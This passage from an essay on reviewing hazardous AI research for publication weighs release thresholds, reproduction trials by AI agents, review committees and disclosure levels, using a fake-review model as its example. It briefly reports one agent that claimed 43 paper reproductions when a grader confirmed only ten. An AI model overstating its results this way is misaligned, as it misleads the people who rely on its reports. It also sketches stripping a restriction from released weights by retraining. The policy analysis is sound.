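| Weights | $100, 1 week | 41% | 93% (5 attempts) | Over 99% (26 attempts) |

The costs and times are made up, but the last three chances per attempt are real success rates. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) had four AI agents try to reproduce the central results of 100 machine-learning papers. The best agent succeeded on 41% of papers whose authors had released code, data and weights. The best rate was 27% for papers without weights and 15% for papers without code.

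At publication-day prices, the threshold falls between the method and the code. The method gives the broker a 48% chance of success, just below the 50% threshold, and the code raises that chance well above it. The weights matter most to the seller, who goes from no realistic chance to a very good one.

The separate question about weights matters if the team tries to make its model safe. Suppose the team restricts the released model to reviews of an imaginary brand of kettle. Nobody selling real kettles could use the model as released. But the release still enables the seller if the seller's AI agent can remove the restriction with $300 of further training, because the remaining $200 pays for two attempts, which give a 65% chance of success.

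### The figures that move the threshold

With the method, the broker needs only one more attempt to reach a 56% chance of success. The broker could afford it if the price of an attempt fell by 20%, which would take about three months at the rate implied by the GPT-2 figures. By the end of the year an attempt would cost $1,000, and the broker would have time for six, with a 62% chance of success. Because the reviewers are looking a year ahead, they should count the method as enabling, which moves the threshold to a point between the announcement and the method. The seller still couldn't afford to train the model from the code, at $800 an attempt.

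Prices matter less than the assumption that attempts are independent. Salunkhe and colleagues ran each agent only once on each paper. If an agent that fails on a paper would fail on it every time, extra attempts don't help. The broker's chances then stay at 15%, 27% and 41%, and no form of release reaches 50%, including the weights. The real chances are probably between these figures and the formula's, though a broker who learns from failures could do better than the formula suggests.

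The success rates are also uncertain. The three rates come from different sets of papers, so the gaps between them don't measure the effect of adding code or weights to the same paper. The agents didn't include any Claude, GPT or Gemini model, because of the cost, so someone with a better agent might do considerably better. Papers in other fields may also be easier to reproduce. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026), the strongest agents worked on social-science papers without the authors' code, and more than 40% of the coefficients and standard errors they produced matched the originals exactly. This suggests that withholding code protects less when a study consists mainly of standard statistics, although the figure isn't a success rate for whole papers.

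A limited budget protects the public only when each attempt is expensive. The average run in *RECLAIM* cost $12.21, including computing time. If each attempt to reproduce the fake-review model cost the same, the seller's $500 would pay for 40 attempts.

The seller might not need to make any of those attempts, because another university could rebuild the model from the published method and release its own weights. If the reviewers put the chance of that within the year at 20%, the method alone gives the seller about a 19% chance of success.

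### Trying to reproduce the result before publication

Reviewers could replace some of these guesses with a trial. In May 1964 the Lawrence Livermore laboratory hired three physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience, and asked them to design a nuclear weapon from unclassified information. They finished in April 1967, after three person-years of work, and the laboratory's experts apparently judged the design credible. Such a trial is a good test of what public information enables, but a researcher can't wait almost three years for permission to publish.

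For software, AI agents have made such trials much faster. Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026) invited people to reproduce papers from a leading machine-learning conference between July 15 and August 2. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that 1,221 participants examined 2,226 papers in those 19 days and fully reproduced 266. A trial can therefore fit into the few weeks that a publication decision normally takes.

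Reviewers wouldn't need a trial for every draft. *Scientist World* (2026) scores each paper from 0 to 10 on how hard it would be for an AI agent to reproduce, with separate scores for coding, compute, running time and data. Reviewers could use a similar score to pick out the doubtful drafts.

In the trial, a vetted team would get exactly what the public would get, along with the actor's budget, tools and deadline, but couldn't ask the authors for help. For the fake-review paper, the team would test its model on a private copy of the shop's filter, so no shopper would see the results. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) reports experiments with a similar design, in which every agent had the same materials and one hour on a single graphics processor, and made eight attempts at each task.

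Repeating the attempt matters because results vary. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (Hans and Bilionis, 2026) reports 12 runs on four papers, in which repeated runs differed in how long they took and how closely they matched the original numbers. In the Hugging Face event, independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers.

A separate grader also has to judge whether the agent succeeded. One agent in *RECLAIM* claimed 43 reproductions, but an independent AI grader confirmed only ten of its runs.

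Even so, clearing a paper takes many failed attempts. If the vetted team tries the fake-review method eight times and fails each time, the true chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 31%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. At that rate, there is a 78% chance that at least one of the broker's four attempts would succeed. To be 95% confident that the broker's chance is below 50%, the team would need 18 failures in a row, which would cost $45,000. At the average price in *RECLAIM*, 18 runs would cost about $220, but papers that are less expensive to test are also less expensive for misusers to reproduce.

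A trial may also fail because the agent gives up too early. The unsuccessful runs in *RECLAIM* used only 29% of their computing allowance on average, so most of the agents stopped long before they had to. A broker who wants the money would tell the agent to keep going, and the trial team should too.

Nobody should run a full trial for experiments as dangerous as those on H5N1. A team could safely test only the harmless steps, so reviewers would have to estimate the rest.

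### Who decides, and when

Reviewers can't take years to decide, as patent courts do, but they can get more time by starting before the paper is drafted.

*Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) proposes a review process for biosecurity research at RAND, a policy institute. Researchers fill in a form when they propose a project, which usually takes under 30 minutes. If the project goes ahead, they fill in a second form within eight weeks of starting, which takes about an hour. They repeat both forms before publication. RAND's leaders make the decision and can ask a board of experts for advice in difficult cases.

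An organisation's leaders may have their own reasons to publish or withhold. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes giving the decision to a named committee made up of the lead researcher, a safety reviewer unconnected with the study and at least one outside expert. The lead researcher knows the work best but has the most to gain from the decision, so it would be better for the committee to hear their evidence without giving them a vote.

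*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais et al., 2026) suggests a more independent body for confidential material. Its five to seven members would be unaffiliated academics and staff of government AI safety institutes, and they would recuse themselves from any case involving a collaborator from the past five years. The trial version would handle at most five papers per conference. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted more than 3,400 papers in 2025, so ordinary reviewers would have to clear nearly all of them with the checklist.

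### Burden of proof and the cost of mistakes

A fair procedure would divide the burden of proof. Whoever wants a restriction should first name the outcome and the actor, and explain how the release would help that actor bring it about. Navaie's committee has to record who could misuse the material, how much harm they might do, what safeguards are possible, which level of disclosure it chose and when it will review the decision. If any of these is missing, that counts against the restriction.

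The authors would then explain what the actor would still lack after reading the paper. If the reviewers doubt the explanation, they can order a trial to test it. If the answer is still unclear, the decision to publish should depend on whether it would be worse to publish a paper that enables the actor or to withhold one that doesn't.

Let d be the amount by which a release raises an actor's chance of success, H the harm that success would do, and W the cost of withholding the release. Withholding is worthwhile if

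d × H > W

Suppose a successful campaign of fake reviews would cost shoppers $300,000, and withholding the code for a year would cost $120,000 in delayed work on better filters. Withholding is worthwhile only if the code raises the broker's chance of success by more than 40 points. That chance is 10% without the code, so the code would have to raise it above 50%, the threshold the reviewers chose.

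With ten such brokers, the harm would be about ten times as large, and a rise of four points would be enough. The announcement alone raises each broker's chance by nine points, but withholding it would also keep the shop's customers from learning that the filter is weak, so W would be higher. For a method that could kill thousands of people, H might be a thousand times W, and a rise of a tenth of a percentage point would then justify withholding the method.

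These calculations depend on guesses, but they show why one fixed threshold can't suit every hazard. Patent law can use the same test for a kettle and a cancer drug because the inventor makes the same bargain with the public in both cases.

Reviewers can't recall a paper they wrongly published, which favours a short delay when something useful will happen during it. If the shop can fix its filter in three months, the delay costs about $30,000 and may prevent most of the harm. If nobody is working on a fix, a three-month delay merely postpones the harm, and reviewers could make the same argument for another delay every three months.

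### Keeping the evidence from the people who check it

The most serious objection to the test is that reviewers would withhold the parts of a paper that other scientists need to find its mistakes.

Released code contains many of those mistakes. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues sampled 100 papers and used an AI system to compare each with its code. They could retrieve code for 87 of the papers, and in those the system reported 609 discrepancies, rating 388 as high or medium severity. Researchers checked 120 of the findings and judged 1.7% incorrect. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) ran an AI workflow on 4,452 published packages of data and code, and it flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices.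 Not every discrepancy changes a paper's conclusion, but nobody could have run these checks if the authors had withheld their code.

The team may have made this kind of mistake in the fake-review paper by testing its model on reviews that the filter had already approved. The model would then be much less dangerous than the team believed, and reviewers would be restricting the code that could reveal the error.

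Navaie tries to avoid this problem by separating evidence from capability. Drug companies keep manufacturing routes secret but publish trial protocols and observed side effects. AI researchers could similarly publish their evidence and restrict the artefacts that would aid misuse. This works well for a paper claiming that a model is safe, but less well for the fake-review paper, because its main claim is that the model can beat the filter, and the only convincing way to check that is to run the model.

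Navaie also describes four levels of disclosure, which the team could use for different parts of its work:

| Level | What it means | Use in the fake-review paper |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Public | The announcement, and the test results in summary |
| L1 | Public with redactions | The method, without the steps that a broker would find hardest |
| L2 | Controlled access | The full method and code, for the shop's engineers and two outside teams |
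| L3 | Delayed release | The weights, once the shop has updated its filter |

L2 limits who gets the material and L3 limits when, so the levels aren't really steps on one scale, and the team can use both at once. The outside teams could check the result under L2 while everyone else waits, and publish their conclusion without the code. Once the shop has updated its filter, reviewers should ask the question about weights again, because a broker might be able to retrain the released model to beat the new filter.

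Controlled access is better for science than the corresponding option in the RAND framework. Atanda and colleagues ask researchers to score the likelihood and the consequences of misuse from 1 to 5. The likelihood scale uses US intelligence agencies' terms for probabilities, so the broker's 48% is roughly an even chance, or a 3. If the reviewers scored the consequences as a 2, Atanda and colleagues would recommend publishing the results without the method or sensitive data. Other scientists would then be unable to test the claim. The framework also includes need-to-know sharing, but for more serious risks and as a replacement for public release.

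The scores can also hide large differences between unlikely disasters. Atanda and colleagues point out that probabilities of 0.01% and 1% fall into the same category, although the expected harm differs a hundredfold. They recommend estimating expected harm directly in such cases. The checklist has the same weakness if reviewers ask only whether an actor's chance reaches 50%, and estimating expected harm would fix that too.

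Sometimes even a few vetted outsiders can't safely see the evidence. Vishwarupe and colleagues, writing about claims that AI models are safe, would then require researchers to narrow their claim to what others can assess. The fake-review team could report that its model beat a copy of the filter in its own tests, but couldn't present this as an established weakness in the shop's defences. This is a fair trade for secrecy, but it does nothing to reassure the shop's customers.

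Independent checking already appears to be rare, even without a hazard rule. In a pilot sample of ten AI alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or external adversarial testing of its central claim. The sample is too small to give a reliable rate, but if such checks are as uncommon as it suggests, sending the restricted code to two outside teams would probably give the fake-review paper more scrutiny than full publication would have.

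### Commercial secrets and work that goes underground

A company could claim to be withholding a training method to prevent misuse when it is mainly worried about competitors. Navaie warns that without a proper procedure, an exception for hazardous information could become "a cover for selective opacity". The committee would therefore publish a log entry for every restriction, listing the committee's members, the type of material withheld and the date of the next review. Outsiders could challenge a restriction, and a new committee, with at least half its members new to the case, would consider the challenge.

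This arrangement makes the committee least independent where the commercial motive is strongest. For research by a company, Navaie lets the company's own safety team replace the outside expert when the relevant knowledge is proprietary, although the more consequential safety claims still need a named external reviewer.

Honest companies often want to withhold research both to prevent misuse and to protect its commercial value, since a model that is good at finding software flaws is both dangerous and valuable. The log should record separately what they withhold for each reason. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes a similar distinction for reports by outside assessors working inside AI companies. It cites a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that would let a company redact commercially sensitive information but not findings that are merely unfavourable.

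Controlled access also gives outsiders a way to test a company's explanation for withholding research. A company worried only about misuse should be willing to show the research to vetted academics who agree to keep it secret. If it refuses everyone, competition is the more likely reason, or at least the company should have to explain why it can't trust those academics.

Reviewers can be biased too. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) recommended recording each paper rejected for its risk, along with its subfield and its authors' institutions. Such a record might show, for example, that reviewers restrict university papers more readily than similar papers from large companies.

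Another objection is that researchers will evade the restrictions. Authors who expect a refusal could post their paper anonymously, move to a country with looser rules or stop telling anyone about their work. A voluntary test can't prevent any of this, and it would be hard to prevent by law. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers requiring high-risk organisations to submit their results to an authority before publication, but notes that outside evaluation of AI models can't work when their development is entirely secret. A strict rule might therefore leave reviewers knowing less about dangerous work than they do now.

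Navaie admits that a laboratory that accepts extra checks alone will be at a disadvantage against competitors that don't. Navaie suggests that conferences make the checks a condition of acceptance, and that funders spread the cost by setting aside 5–10% of their safety-research budgets for grants to teams that try to refute important claims. These measures give researchers a reason to take part only if a restricted paper still counts toward their careers. Conferences could accept a paper whose code only vetted teams have seen, and list the teams' findings with it. Researchers could also publish a secure hash of the withheld files, so they can show they had them first if a rival later announces the same result.
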